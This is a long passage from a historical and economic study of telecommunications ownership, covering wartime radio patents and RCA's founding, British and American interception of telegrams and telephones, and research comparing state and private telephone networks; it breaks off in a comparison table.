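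De Forest's three-part tube contained all the parts of Fleming's. In September 1916 a court ruled that De Forest had infringed Marconi's patent on Fleming's tube and that Marconi had infringed De Forest's patent. Neither company could make the three-part tube without the other's consent, and nobody else could make it without consent from both. Four parties also claimed the feedback circuit, which returns part of a tube's output to its input, and the Supreme Court did not settle that dispute until 1934.

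The law on military suppliers was just as uncertain. Under an act of 1910, a patent owner could seek payment in the Court of Claims if the government used an invention without a licence. In 1915 American Marconi tried to stop a Navy supplier, Emil Simon, from making equipment that it said infringed its patents. Two federal courts ruled that Marconi could claim only against the government. Other manufacturers took the rulings as protection and began building Navy designs, which combined several companies' inventions.

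On March 4, 1918, the Supreme Court reversed the Simon ruling. In a related case about ship turbines, *Cramp & Sons Co. v. Curtis Turbine Co* (1918), it held that the 1910 act did not automatically license the government's suppliers to use patents. Manufacturers threatened to stop production. On March 29 Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the Navy, wrote to De Forest's company accepting certain government responsibilities for patent claims, and he offered similar letters to other suppliers that needed them. On July 1 Congress required patent owners to seek payment for anything made by or for the government by suing the United States, so they could no longer halt production.

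The promise came only after suppliers had spent the first eleven of the war's nineteen months relying on a reading of the law that turned out to be wrong.

Using private radio patents was also fairly cheap for the government. After the war a government board reviewed 1,400 contracts for radio equipment worth $40.4 million. Seven companies claimed a total of $14.9 million, and 17 others named no figure. Marconi first listed 350 patents that it thought the government had infringed, then cut the list to four. The board recommended $2.87 million in all, about 7 percent of what the equipment had cost. Congress left the matter to the Court of Claims, where the government eventually settled nearly every claim.

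### From hundreds of tubes to a million

When the United States entered the war, American manufacturers made no more than 300 or 400 vacuum tubes a week. Squier (1919), in *Vacuum Tubes*, reported a recent rate of more than a million a year, roughly fifty times the earlier rate. Operators could now replace a tube without readjusting the set, even though the gap between filament and grid in one model was only three-hundredths of an inch. Squier thought engineers had made at least a decade's normal progress in under two years. As the Army's chief signal officer, he was praising his own organization, but the production figures support his claim at least for manufacturing.

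The Navy reported gains of its own. The range of aircraft radio grew from 100 miles to 500, and about 1,000 radiotelephones went into submarine chasers, destroyers and battleships. When the Navy replaced the manufacturers' control boxes for vacuum tubes with its own design, the price fell sharply and deliveries rose tenfold. By the armistice it was looking after 229 coastal stations, up from 49 before the war, and about 3,775 ship stations.

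The Navy decided to use existing companies instead of starting a new one, but it gave them little freedom. Howeth (1963), in *Procurement and Installation of Radio Equipment During World War I*, explains how Stanford Hooper, head of the Navy's Radio Division, placed the orders. With Roosevelt's approval, he dropped competitive bidding and usually assigned each item to at least two companies, which had two days to name a price. If a company seemed to be profiteering, Hooper ordered it to work for its costs plus 10 percent. If only one company could make an item, he told it to teach a second. A few companies objected until the Navy hinted that it might take over their factories.

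The Navy's operation of radio stations explains little of the growth in tube production. General Electric (GE), Western Electric and De Forest made the tubes, and Army engineers set the standards and inspection methods. None of this required the Navy to run coastal stations. Running them helped more with long-distance reception, because engineers from the Navy, Marconi and GE could use them to test ways to reduce static. The Navy also gave GE's Ernst Alexanderson information on all the competing systems, which rival companies would have been very unlikely to share.

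Neither large orders nor the patent rule would have been enough alone. Before April 1917, suppliers already thought the courts had protected them from patent suits, yet they were making very few tubes. Production rose sharply only when the armed forces ordered in bulk. After the war, the government could no longer shield companies that sold to private customers, and the deadlock returned. The civilian market was much smaller than the wartime one, but its customers wanted tubes that no company could safely sell them. In January 1920 the Navy warned GE and AT&T that the shortage of tubes was endangering lives at sea.

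### Why Congress refused permanent control

The campaign for a Navy monopoly began before the war. A bill introduced by Representative Joshua Alexander would have let Navy stations compete for commercial messages and let the Navy buy any coastal station whose owner wished to sell. In December 1916 Daniels asked Congress to go further by buying every commercial station within two years and licensing no new ones. American Marconi objected that the government would set its competitors' rates but not its own. The war interrupted the hearings.

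The Navy then bought stations without waiting for Congress to act on the bill. In May 1918 it paid $1.6 million for the patents and eight shore stations of the Federal Telegraph Company, which said that Marconi was trying to buy them. Hooper also persuaded the Shipping Board, which controlled the merchant fleet, to buy the radio sets that its ships leased from Marconi. According to Howeth, an earlier arrangement with the Board was officially meant to keep its orders from disrupting military ones, but the real motive was to weaken Marconi and help Daniels win his monopoly. Marconi would not sell the ship sets unless the government also bought its coastal stations. The Navy agreed, and on November 30, 1918, nineteen days after the armistice, the government bought 330 ship sets and 45 coastal stations for $1.45 million.

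By December the Navy owned all but sixteen of the country's commercial shore stations, according to the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918). This angered the committee that had to approve the bill, although Daniels may have expected it to make approval a formality. Representative George Edmonds accused Daniels of taking over the commercial systems "without the consent of Congress" (quoted in Howeth, *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, 1963).

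Marconi led the opposition again, with help from the National Wireless Association. The American Radio Relay League, an amateur group, had surprised other amateurs by supporting the 1917 bill. By the end of 1918 its members had been off the air for twenty months, and it campaigned against the new version. A Navy amendment won many amateurs over, but not the industry. On January 16, 1919, the committee voted unanimously to shelve the bill, with Democrats joining the Republicans, who had just won the midterm elections and favoured private ownership.

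The government was also divided. The Commerce Department licensed stations, the Army had its own radio service, and several departments later claimed a say in policy. Even Rear Admiral William Bullard, whom Daniels chose in early 1919 to direct naval communications, told Daniels he did not support a government monopoly. These disagreements probably hurt Daniels's case less than the purchases did, since the committee was angry about money spent without its knowledge. Daniels tried again in July 1919 and failed, and the government returned the remaining private stations on March 1, 1920.

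### An American company instead

Most naval officers now wanted a strong private company under American control. They were immediately worried about the Alexanderson alternator, a large rotating generator made by GE that produced steady radio waves powerful enough to cross an ocean. The Navy had one at New Brunswick, New Jersey, and considered that station its best of the war. After the armistice, British Marconi offered GE more than $3 million for 24 alternators and exclusive rights to use them. Britain already dominated the undersea cables, and officials feared it would now dominate radio too.

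The government had no clear power to forbid the sale, so it tried to persuade GE not to sell. *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) describes how Bullard and Hooper met GE's directors in New York in April 1919 and appealed to their patriotism. Bullard also privately told Owen Young, one of the directors, that President Wilson was concerned. Wilson's role came under scrutiny only in 1929, after he and Bullard had died, so the evidence for it is largely other people's memories. The directors ended the talks with Marconi, which left GE without a buyer for a machine it had spent over $1 million on. The naval officers suggested that GE set up its own international radio company.

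By the end of May they had drafted a charter. Under it, the Navy would ask Congress to give the new company a monopoly of long-distance radio, the company and the government would share patents, and a senior naval officer would attend board meetings. Daniels hesitated because the plan seemed to create a monopoly. GE went ahead without a charter and bought British Marconi's shares in American Marconi. The British directors were reluctant but sold, partly because they thought Congress might outlaw foreign control of American stations anyway.

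GE founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on October 17, 1919. RCA's directors and officers had to be American citizens, and foreigners could hold and vote no more than 20 percent of the stock. RCA took over American Marconi's stations, patents and staff. Its board invited Wilson to name a naval officer to present the government's views, and he approved Bullard.

RCA still lacked the patents for a complete radio system. The Navy urged GE and AT&T to share theirs, and in July 1920 they signed a cross-licence, which let each company use the other's inventions. Westinghouse joined in 1921. By then RCA owned or could use more than 2,000 patents, and it was the exclusive American seller of the radio equipment that GE and Westinghouse made. Like the wartime patent rule, these contracts let companies use each other's inventions, but only companies inside the group.

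### What the state got, and the cost to competition

The government got much of what it wanted without buying the company. RCA was under American control and soon had radio links with Britain, Japan and Norway, followed by agreements with Poland, Germany and France. But the Navy's influence depended on goodwill. RCA refused to share patents with the government, so RCA never got a licence for the government's more than 140 patents.

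RCA also refused to sell tubes to competing ship-radio companies, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper complained to Young in December 1920 that a few people at RCA were determined to exercise a monopoly. The Navy could no longer get modern equipment through competitive bidding, because no outside manufacturer had enough patents. In August 1922 RCA began allowing competing ship stations to use its tubes, but on terms so strict that Howeth doubts any competitor could have survived for long.

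Howeth says the charter's planners expected RCA to license reputable manufacturers freely. He also says the draft contained nothing about making or selling equipment, so it might not have required this. Still, the Navy lost its best chance to demand such licensing when Daniels, fearing a monopoly, declined to support the charter. A monopoly formed anyway, and by December 1921 Hooper, who had wanted a single American company for long-distance radio, was telling Senator Elihu Root that monopoly was "a very bad thing".

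The harm to the public is harder to measure. Howeth thinks the big companies' patent policy slowed radio for more than five years. Yet sales of receivers rose from 100,000 in 1922 to 550,000 in 1923, and many came from small manufacturers that RCA had not licensed. RCA sued some of them, which caused a public outcry and led Congress to order a Federal Trade Commission investigation. RCA began licensing competitors on fairer terms in 1927. The Justice Department brought an antitrust suit in 1930. Under a 1932 settlement, GE and Westinghouse had to give up their shares in RCA, and the patent agreements stopped being exclusive.

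In the Radio Act of 1927, Congress barred any company from holding a station licence if foreigners could vote more than a fifth of its stock. That rule protected American control of radio no matter how many companies competed. If Congress had passed it in 1919, the Navy would have had much less reason to want a single national company.

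## Interception on public and private networks

The rule against foreign control of American radio stations did not settle when the government itself could read private messages. Burleson wanted government control to keep spies off the wires, but protecting a network from enemies is different from giving the government access to it. Britain and the United States are useful to compare because the British state owned most of its networks, while American networks were almost always private.

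### Protecting the lines from an enemy

In 1914 British companies owned about half of the world's undersea cables. The most important publicly owned cable crossed the Pacific and belonged jointly to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Defence planners wanted routes that touched only British territory, and enough of them to survive an attack. In 1911 they calculated that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain.

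Hours after Britain declared war, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. In September the German cruiser *Nürnberg* cut the publicly owned Pacific cable at Fanning Island, and in November a landing party from another cruiser, the *Emden*, wrecked a private company's station in the Cocos Islands. The station's operators called for help by radio, and an Australian warship disabled the *Emden* that morning. Spare routes, quick repairs and a strong navy protected the British network, whoever owned each cable.

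Without its own cables, Germany had to use radio, which anyone could pick up, or other countries' lines. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. He sent the offer in code over a diplomatic route that the American government had let Germany use. The route passed through Britain, which allowed British naval codebreakers to copy and decipher the telegram. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

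The telephone link between London and Washington was just as exposed in the Second World War. The British Post Office ran one end and AT&T the other, and a scrambler disguised speech on the radio path between them. By 1942 engineers from the German post office could unscramble it. AT&T's laboratories then built a much stronger encryption system for the US Army, which began using it in 1943. Better encryption solved the problem without a change of ownership at either end.

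### Two reorganizations of Britain's overseas cables

In the late 1920s a new short-wave radio service, which Marconi had built for the Post Office, was so cheap that it took much of the cable companies' business. The armed forces still wanted cables, because radio was easier to intercept. Partly for that reason, Britain and its dominions backed a merger of the cable companies with Marconi's radio services in 1929. Under the deal, the merged private company leased the Post Office's short-wave stations and bought the publicly owned Pacific cable. The company had to stay under British control, and the government could take it over in wartime.

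The company took the name Cable and Wireless in 1934. Britain's Labour government nationalized it on January 1, 1947. Australia and New Zealand had pressed for public ownership, and a Commonwealth conference had recommended it for each country's overseas services. Supporters expected public owners to coordinate the system better and to maintain the cables that the armed forces needed, even if radio was more profitable. The government had had the power to read the company's telegrams since 1920, without owning it.

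### A power to collect every overseas telegram

British censors examined overseas telegrams throughout the First World War. The government wanted to keep receiving them in peacetime, and section 4 of the *Official Secrets Act, 1920* allowed it to. A minister could sign a warrant requiring anyone who owned or controlled an overseas cable or radio link to produce telegrams. One warrant could cover all telegrams, without any suspicion of the senders.

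The power applied to private companies as well as the Post Office, including American companies with offices in London. In December 1920 Western Union's Newcomb Carlton told a US Senate committee that the British authorities were collecting his company's messages, keeping them for a few hours and then returning them.

Most of the public had probably forgotten about this by February 21, 1967, when the journalist Chapman Pincher reported in the *Daily Express* that the security authorities routinely examined private cables. A Ministry of Defence press officer had dismissed the story as "ludicrous", according to Hansard's record of a later Lords debate. Sources confirmed to *The Spectator* (1967) that a government van regularly took cables to the ministry.

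Prime Minister Harold Wilson accused the newspaper of breaching two D notices, official requests to editors not to publish certain secrets. An inquiry led by Lord Radcliffe, a judge, found no breach and no serious inaccuracy in the article. It also found that the practice was not new and that sorters put aside only a small percentage of telegrams for inspection. The Attorney General quoted these findings in Hansard's *The D Notice System* but maintained that the article gave a false impression and had damaged national security.

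Wilson would not tell MPs whether a section 4 warrant was in force, according to Hansard (1967). The public learned of the practice from Pincher's article, but the power remained in law for another 18 years.

### Telephone tapping without a statute

The government followed even fewer formalities on its own telephone network. Until 1937 the police and the Security Service (MI5) arranged taps directly with the head of the Post Office, without a minister's warrant. The Post Office believed that anyone running a telephone network could legally listen to its lines. In 1937 ministers decided to require a warrant from the Home Secretary for taps, as they did for opening letters, but they did not put this into law.

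The Committee of Privy Councillors (1957), chaired by the judge Norman Birkett, made this history public. The government had appointed it after the Home Secretary let the Bar Council see transcripts of a gangster's telephone calls for its investigation of a barrister who had dealings with him. The committee called the disclosure a mistake. The government accepted its recommendations that warrants expire after a month or two, that officials review them monthly, and that the Home Office keep full records.

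The committee counted an average of 130 telephone interceptions and 501 interceptions of letters and telegrams a year between 1937 and 1956. It concluded that officials had used the power carefully, but its evidence came mostly from the people who had used it, and many records no longer existed. The Home Office had destroyed its index of security warrants in 1947 at MI5's suggestion, and for years the London police had destroyed warrants once they were cancelled. The count also appears to leave out telegrams collected under the 1920 Act, which the committee did not discuss. If Radcliffe was right that collecting these telegrams was an old practice, the state was looking at far more messages than the published figures show.

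One of the committee's three members, Patrick Gordon Walker, wanted the police to stop almost all tapping. He calculated that interceptions led to only 0.13 percent of the London police's arrests for indictable offences. The majority replied that those arrested included some of the most important criminals. Hansard's *Telephone Tapping* records that two years later he moved a motion criticizing the Home Secretary for failing to ensure that nobody intercepted a call without a warrant.

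All three members of the Birkett committee agreed that the government should not regularly publish interception figures. The Home Secretary refused to give the total for 1957 (Hansard, 1958), and the next official figures came 23 years after Birkett's, according to State Research's *Telephone tapping* (1980).

#### The Malone case

In 1978 James Malone, an antique dealer on trial for handling stolen goods, learned from a detective's notebook that the police had tapped one of his calls. He was never convicted, and he sued the police. The English judge, Robert Megarry, ruled in 1979 that the tap was lawful because "there is nothing to make it unlawful". He added that telephone tapping badly needed legislation.

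The government refused to legislate. The Home Secretary said interception depended on secrecy, and that a statute would let courts inquire into it. He thought ministers' responsibility to Parliament was enough. In 1981 the government defeated an attempt by some MPs to make interception without a warrant a crime.

Malone took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. *Case of Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984) held that Britain had violated his right to privacy, because its law did not make clear which limits bound the government and which it could change at will. The court did accept that official procedures had kept the number of warrants fairly low. Warrants in force rose only from 237 at the end of 1958 to 308 at the end of 1978, while the number of telephones more than tripled over roughly the same period.

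The judgment also covered records of the numbers a customer had dialled. The police could not demand these without a court summons, but the Post Office sometimes supplied them voluntarily in serious cases. A Home Office circular of 1977 told the police that the Post Office could, after a telephone call, authorize them to see a telegram if the crime was serious and the matter urgent. The Home Office withdrew that advice as misleading in May 1984, three months after the hearing in Strasbourg.

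The UK Parliament's *Interception of Communications Act 1985* made unauthorized interception a crime and set out when a minister could issue a warrant. It created a tribunal for complaints and a commissioner to review the warrants, and it repealed section 4 of the 1920 Act.

### American companies' secret arrangements

Soon after returning the wires in 1919, the American government regained access to the companies' messages. Herbert Yardley, who ran a codebreaking office for the Army and the State Department, asked the telegraph companies for copies of foreign governments' telegrams. Western Union agreed that year, and others followed. Western Union was therefore secretly supplying telegrams to American codebreakers when Carlton, its president, told the Senate about British codebreakers.

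Yardley's office had its greatest success at the Washington naval conference of 1921–1922. It read Japanese instructions showing that Japan would accept six large warships for every ten American ones, so American negotiators knew they could hold out for that ratio. The companies became less willing to help later in the decade, and the State Department withdrew its funding in 1929.

The next arrangement, codenamed SHAMROCK, was much larger. *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a report from the Church Committee's Senate inquiry of 1975 and 1976, describes how Army codebreakers approached ITT, RCA and Western Union in August 1945. Wartime censorship was ending, and the Army wanted to keep copying foreign governments' telegrams. The companies' lawyers advised against it because the Communications Act of 1934 restricted the disclosure of messages, but all three companies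 joined. The National Security Agency (NSA) inherited the programme when President Truman set up the agency in 1952.

At first there was probably too much paper tape and microfilm to select messages by content. That changed when the companies began storing telegrams on magnetic tape. By 1964 the NSA could search RCA's traffic by computer for names on its watch lists, which later included Americans active in the civil rights and antiwar movements. Couriers carried the tapes from New York to Maryland and back each day until 1966, when the CIA rented a Manhattan office where the tapes could be copied and disguised it as a television tape business.

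In the last two or three years of SHAMROCK, which began with the telegrams of foreign governments, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. RCA and ITT were handing over almost all their international traffic. According to the Church Committee, the companies apparently never asked what the NSA was selecting and never learned that it included anything except foreign messages.

The NSA also monitored some international telephone links. In 1970 the federal drugs bureau wanted to listen to calls from public telephones in New York but concluded that it could not legally tap them. It turned to the NSA, which instead monitored the links to South America, which gave it access to calls from cities across the United States. The NSA stopped this work for the bureau in 1973, after the CIA decided that it counted as law enforcement.

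### How the American programme ended

The courts indirectly helped expose the NSA's work. In 1973 Justice Department lawyers discovered the watch lists while checking whether any government body had listened to the defendants in a criminal case. The attorney general told the NSA that the lists were of "questionable legality". The agency's director had already suspended reports from the main watch-list programme.

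The defence secretary ended SHAMROCK on May 15, 1975. NSA officials said that it had become less useful and the risk of exposure had grown. The Senate had set up the Church Committee in January. Its staff were searching documents about the CIA when they found references to the telegrams, according to the NSA's *Time of Investigations Part 1*. Newspapers published parts of the story that summer, while the committee was still pressing the NSA for details. Senator Frank Church read an account into the public record in November, over the administration's objections.

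The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a special court to approve surveillance for intelligence purposes. The government generally needed that court's permission to intercept messages to or from people in the United States on a wire inside the country. Exceptions included lines that only foreign governments used. The law would have ruled out SHAMROCK as the NSA had run it. It had judges decide whether to approve interception, whereas Britain left that decision to ministers even after 1985.

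Newspapers exposed secret collection in both the United States and Britain, but the exposure led to action sooner in the United States. Congress could investigate an administration that did not control it, while Harold Wilson's government had a majority in the Commons. Britain acted only after an international court ruled against it.

### Could a private company refuse?

Supporters of private ownership can argue that a company is able to refuse requests that a government department would have to comply with. When the Army first asked ITT to take part in SHAMROCK, an ITT official "very definitely and finally refused." The Army's representatives then persuaded Western Union to take part, returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company not cooperating. ITT's president agreed the same day, provided that the attorney general did not find the programme illegal.

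RCA and Western Union also wanted the attorney general's view. The Church Committee found no document in which he gave the assurances they sought in 1945, yet all three companies were taking part by October. In 1947 they demanded further promises, and the defence secretary, James Forrestal, told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution but warned that he could not bind his successors. The companies asked for assurances again in 1949 and apparently never afterwards. They also feared that their workers' union would expose them. That fear may have restrained them more than the law did, since it gave them a reason to involve as few employees as possible.

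The companies' practical conditions had mixed effects. An RCA official did not want company employees involved, so he rejected a plan for them to pick out the relevant telegrams. Instead, he gave the Army all the international tapes to sort for itself, which gave the government more access. Western Union insisted on using its own staff, and for most of the programme it supplied only selected foreign messages and everything sent to one country.

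The clearest refusal came from Western Union's international business, a separate company from 1963. An executive remembered finding an NSA microfilm machine on the transmission floor in about 1965 and demanding a written request. He thought the NSA had then removed it. The agency's documents date the discovery to 1968 and do not show what happened to the machine. In 1972 company officials discovered that they were still handing over messages sent to one country, and stopped. This ended a private company's part in the interception after 27 years, three years before the government ended the rest.

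After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush let the NSA conduct some surveillance without going through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, created in 1978. Several telephone companies helped. Qwest, a smaller one, refused to hand over its customers' calling records, and its former chief executive later said the government had shown no court order or other legal authority. The refusal protected those records, but the NSA could still get records from Qwest's larger competitors. A refusal matters most when the government has no other supplier, or when the company makes its refusal public.

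Public owners can also impose conditions on access. From 1937, British ministers required warrants for interception on a network that the state already owned. But their successors could have dropped the rule without telling anyone, and customers who objected had no other telephone company to join.

### Ownership and written law

Ownership did affect how much the British government had to put into law. It obtained a statute in 1920 to make private cable companies hand over messages, but tapped telephones on its own network for decades without one. Ministers lost direct control of the Post Office when it became a public corporation in 1969, so the law making that change had to state that they could require it to hand over messages. The sale of British Telecom in 1984 gave the government another reason, besides the Malone judgment, to define its powers over the network.

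A written power can still be very broad, as the one in the 1920 Act was. But MPs can read it and vote to change it, and a court can decide whether officials have gone beyond it. These checks are harder to apply to an understanding between the police and the head of the Post Office.

Private ownership of the telegraph companies did not guarantee that a written law would govern interception in the United States. In June 1948 Forrestal's office asked Congress to let agencies chosen by the president obtain foreign governments' messages. A Senate committee approved the proposal, but not unanimously, and let its chairman decide whether to send it to the full Senate. Forrestal's representative told the chairman that the administration did not want a public debate so late in the session. The proposal went no further, and the companies kept supplying telegrams to the government for another 27 years.

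## What comparisons across countries and companies show

Researchers can easily compare countries by how many telephones they had, but not by how many private messages their governments secretly read. By the early twentieth century, the Telegraph Union, an international body based in Bern, was publishing annual figures on each country's telephone service. Economists have used such figures to study whether state networks generally grew more slowly than private ones and, if so, whether ownership was the reason.

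### Europe before the First World War

Wallsten's 2001 paper compares countries around the world in 1913 and follows European countries from 1892 to 1914. It adjusts for income per head, since people in richer countries bought more telephones regardless of who ran the network. Where the data allowed, it also uses fixed effects, which adjust for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected every country at once.

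Countries with state monopolies had substantially fewer telephones per person and higher long-distance prices than countries with private provision. They also had worse rural service, although supporters of a state monopoly usually expect it to use profits from cities to fund rural lines. Elsewhere, small places often got telephone service before a national network reached them. Swedish villages formed co-operatives, and independent American telephone companies found it easier to win customers in towns that AT&T had ignored than in cities where it was already established.

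Even under private ownership, countries had fewer telephones and higher prices where licences let the state take a company's assets. In Wallsten's 2005 article, the countries with the most telephones and the lowest prices were those where companies competed and the government did not threaten to take their property.

At the end of 1913, Sweden had 235,373 telephones, or about 42 per 1,000 people, compared with 8 in Belgium and 7 in France. Policy explains only part of that gap. Ericsson's *The Nordic marvel* points out that Bell never patented the telephone in Scandinavia. Stockholm is also built on islands, which made telephones especially useful there.

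Sweden is also an odd example of private success. The state owned slightly more than two-thirds of its telephones in 1913, according to *Sweden*, a statistical handbook of the period, and the main private company in Stockholm owned most of the rest. But anyone could legally set up a telephone network, so the state had to compete for customers.

The American figures show the same pattern. Purple Motes' *leaders in the early spread of telephone service* (2010) shows that in 1893 the United States had considerably fewer telephones per head than Sweden, New Zealand, Switzerland and Norway. New Zealand and Switzerland had state monopolies, while Bell's patents gave the United States a private one. After the patents expired, thousands of competitors entered the market, and by 1914 the United States had more than twice as many telephones per head as any of those four countries. AT&T used such comparisons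 to argue for private ownership, but its own record during its decades as a private monopoly was much less impressive.

Ownership may still have made a difference. An earlier version of Wallsten's 2001 paper finds that state monopolies did substantially worse than private ones. Switzerland and New Zealand may have run their telephone networks better than most governments did.

### Did poor service lead to state ownership?

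Governments often took over telephone networks where service was already poor, so state ownership could be correlated with slow growth even if it didn't cause it. Wallsten found that countries with state telegraphs were more likely to have state telephones, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Most European governments owned telegraphs decades before the telephone existed, so many of them probably took over telephones out of habit rather than because service was bad.

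But the finding does not show that state ownership caused the slow growth. Using the telegraph as a kind of natural experiment requires assuming that it affected the telephone only by making state ownership more likely. That assumption is false for Britain, where the government taxed and restricted private telephone companies while it had telegraph revenue to protect. Sweden's government also ran the telegraph, but telephones spread quickly there, so a state telegraph did not have to hold back the telephone if the law let others compete.

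Fixed effects are of limited help here. They remove lasting differences between countries, but the estimated effect of a state monopoly then depends on countries that changed their system between 1892 and 1914. Germany, Switzerland and France had state monopolies throughout those years. *Telecommunications Regulation in U.S. States* (Wallsten 2007) wrongly lists France as having had one from the start of telephone service. Britain bought its last large telephone company only two years before the data end. Italy took over its telephones in 1907, after attempts to build a long-distance network had failed in the 1890s. Its government stepped in because service was already poor, and fixed effects cannot remove the bias this causes.

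### Regulators and competition in the American states

American states had similar laws and no state telephone monopolies, which makes them easier to compare than countries. Only Louisiana regulated telephone companies in 1902, but 39 states did by 1913. Wallsten combined census figures for 1902, 1907 and 1912 with AT&T's surveys of the regulators.

The national average rose from about 3 telephones per 100 people to 9 over that decade. Wallsten's estimates imply that a state with ten years of regulation had about 3 fewer telephones per 100 people than it would otherwise have had. States that required a regulator's approval for mergers had about 3 more. Wallsten suggests that new regulators created uncertainty and sometimes helped AT&T build its monopoly, while requiring approval for mergers preserved competition for longer.

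These effects are surprisingly large, and some of them may come from how he measured growth. If one state goes from 1 telephone per 100 people to 3 and another goes from 5 to 15, both have tripled, but the first has gained 2 and the second 10. With an average gain of 6, the first state appears to have fallen behind by 4. Southern states had the fewest telephones and tended to regulate first, but fewer than a tenth of them controlled mergers. Their low starting point could make regulation look harmful and merger control look helpful. State fixed effects adjust for the lower starting level but not for the smaller gain that followed from it.

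Wallsten also found fewer telephones in states that either AT&T or the independents dominated. His measure adds the squares of the two groups' market shares, so an even split scores 0.5 and a 90–10 split scores 0.82. But a state where AT&T served the cities and independents served the farms could also score 0.5, even if nobody there had a choice of company. The evidence from before and after Bell's patents expired is more convincing. Afterward, the number of telephones grew several times faster, and AT&T's revenue per telephone for local service fell from $70 in 1895 to $33 in 1905. Revenue fell partly because AT&T expanded into smaller, cheaper towns, but it did so largely because of competition.

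### What happened when governments sold their networks

Before 1980 only the United States, Canada, the Philippines and a few Caribbean countries had regulated, privately owned telephone companies. By 2000 more than 80 countries had sold at least part of their state network. These sales, the reverse of the earlier takeovers, offer another way to compare state and private ownership.

*The Impact of Privatization and Competition in the Telecommunications Sector* (Li and Xu, 2004) examines reforms around the world in the 1990s. Full privatization, which gave private owners control, was associated with larger networks and higher productivity. Partial sales that left the state in control had little measurable effect. Privatization worked better alongside competition, which helped extend networks and limit price increases.

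By contrast, Wallsten (1999) found few benefits from privatization alone in 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. Privatization by itself was even associated with lower capacity for new connections, although the results were better where an independent regulator oversaw the private company. Competition was associated with more lines, more payphones and cheaper local calls. A later study of 86 developing countries by Carsten Fink and colleagues found that privatization and competition each helped, and helped more together.

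The studies disagree partly because governments often sold the company, admitted competitors and created a regulator within a few years of each other. Researchers can separate the effects only by using countries that made one of these changes without the others, and those countries may differ in other ways. Many governments also promised the buyer a temporary monopoly, which raised the sale price but delayed competition, leaving customers with a private monopoly in place of a public one.

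Britain took a middle course, selling British Telecom in 1984 but licensing only one small rival, Mercury, and keeping others out until at least 1991. Newbery (2006), in *The Relationship Between Regulation and Competition Policy for Network Industries*, cites three economists who judged that British Telecom gained most from this policy. The government then opened the market fully, and by 1995 more than 150 operators had licences to compete.

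New Zealand opened its telephone market to competition and then sold its network in 1990 without creating a specialist regulator. A competitor, Clear, won 21 percent of domestic long-distance traffic by 1995. But Clear and the former monopoly could not agree on a price for access to the monopoly's local lines, and their dispute went through three courts and lasted until 1995. Competition needed a regulator there because Clear's customers had to reach people on its rival's network.

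The European Union required its members to open telephone service to competition in 1998. By 2000 its fifteen members had overtaken the United States in fixed and mobile lines per head, according to Cave and colleagues. But in 2011–2012 fast broadband reached only 54 percent of European households, compared with 82 percent of American ones. One study that Cave and colleagues cite found that forcing old monopolies to rent out their lines made new companies invest more but reduced total investment. Competition between companies with their own wires generally produced better results.

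Networks also grew very quickly in some countries that kept them in state hands. The Financial Times' *Public Telecoms 2.0* gives China as an example and warns against crediting policy with gains that new technology would have brought anyway. The best studies partly address this problem by comparing countries that reformed with countries that did not over the same years. China is also a poor example of state monopoly, because in 1994 it set up a second state-owned operator to compete with the first.

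The evidence favors competition more consistently than it favors either public or private ownership. Competition accompanied faster growth in the United States after 1894, in Scandinavia, and in Africa and Latin America, even when the competitors were state-owned companies. The results for ownership depend on whether private owners have real control and secure property, and whether anyone regulates them. Competition and ownership are hard to separate in practice, though, because a state that owns a network has a reason to keep competitors out, as Winnipeg's committee did in 1912.

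### Bell's patents and the decree of 1956

AT&T was a regulated private monopoly whose research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in most electronics. AT&T could afford such research because it had steady revenue and little fear of losing customers to a competitor.

In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T for shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. AT&T bought nearly all its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric, and the department wanted to separate the two. Under the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most other industries. It also had to license all of its roughly 7,800 existing patents free of charge.

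In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) used citations to measure how much other inventors built on these patents. They compared how often later patents cited each Bell patent with how often they cited similar patents from other companies. In the first five years after the decree, innovation that built on Bell's patents was 17 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, mostly because of young and small companies.

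The increase lasted, but Watzinger and colleagues found it only outside telecommunications. A small electronics company could use a Bell patent in a product for any customer. A new maker of telephone exchanges could use the patents too, but it had almost nobody to sell to, because AT&T owned most of the country's telephone network and still bought from Western Electric.

The decree came after Bell had made the inventions, so its success does not prove that AT&T would have done as much research if it had expected to give the results away. Free licensing was also not the only way to spread the inventions. AT&T began licensing its transistor patents for a fee in 1952 and held meetings to teach other companies how to make transistors. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) reports that use of the technology then spread rapidly and that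 a later cut in royalties made little further difference, which suggests that access and teaching mattered more than the exact price.

State monopolies had excellent laboratories too. Britain's Dollis Hill and France's CNET produced advanced designs, but customers had to wait until the network's owner chose to install them. AT&T's customers sometimes had to wait for a regulator as well. AT&T wanted to offer voicemail in the late 1970s, but the Federal Communications Commission delayed it until 1988 because it feared ordinary telephone customers would end up paying for the new service. The economist Jerry Hausman, whose work Newbery cites, estimated that by 1994 voicemail was worth $1.27 billion a year to its users. He thought a similar delay to mobile telephones might have cost consumers as much as $100 billion in total. These estimates depend heavily on guesses about what people would have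 paid, but the delays show that private ownership did not guarantee the quick use of new technology.

### The seven cases side by side

The table adds Britain's 1947 nationalization of Cable and Wireless to the six main takeovers.

| Case | Motive and form | Payment | Prices and growth | Innovation | Security | Accountability | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British telegraph, 1870 | High prices and thin service; purchase with a legal monopoly | About £10 million, including railways and repairs | Average charge roughly halved; traffic tripled in about five years; later deficits | Little evidence | A crime for staff to disclose messages | Parliament set rates; officials overspent without its consent | Transfer to British Telecom in 1981 |
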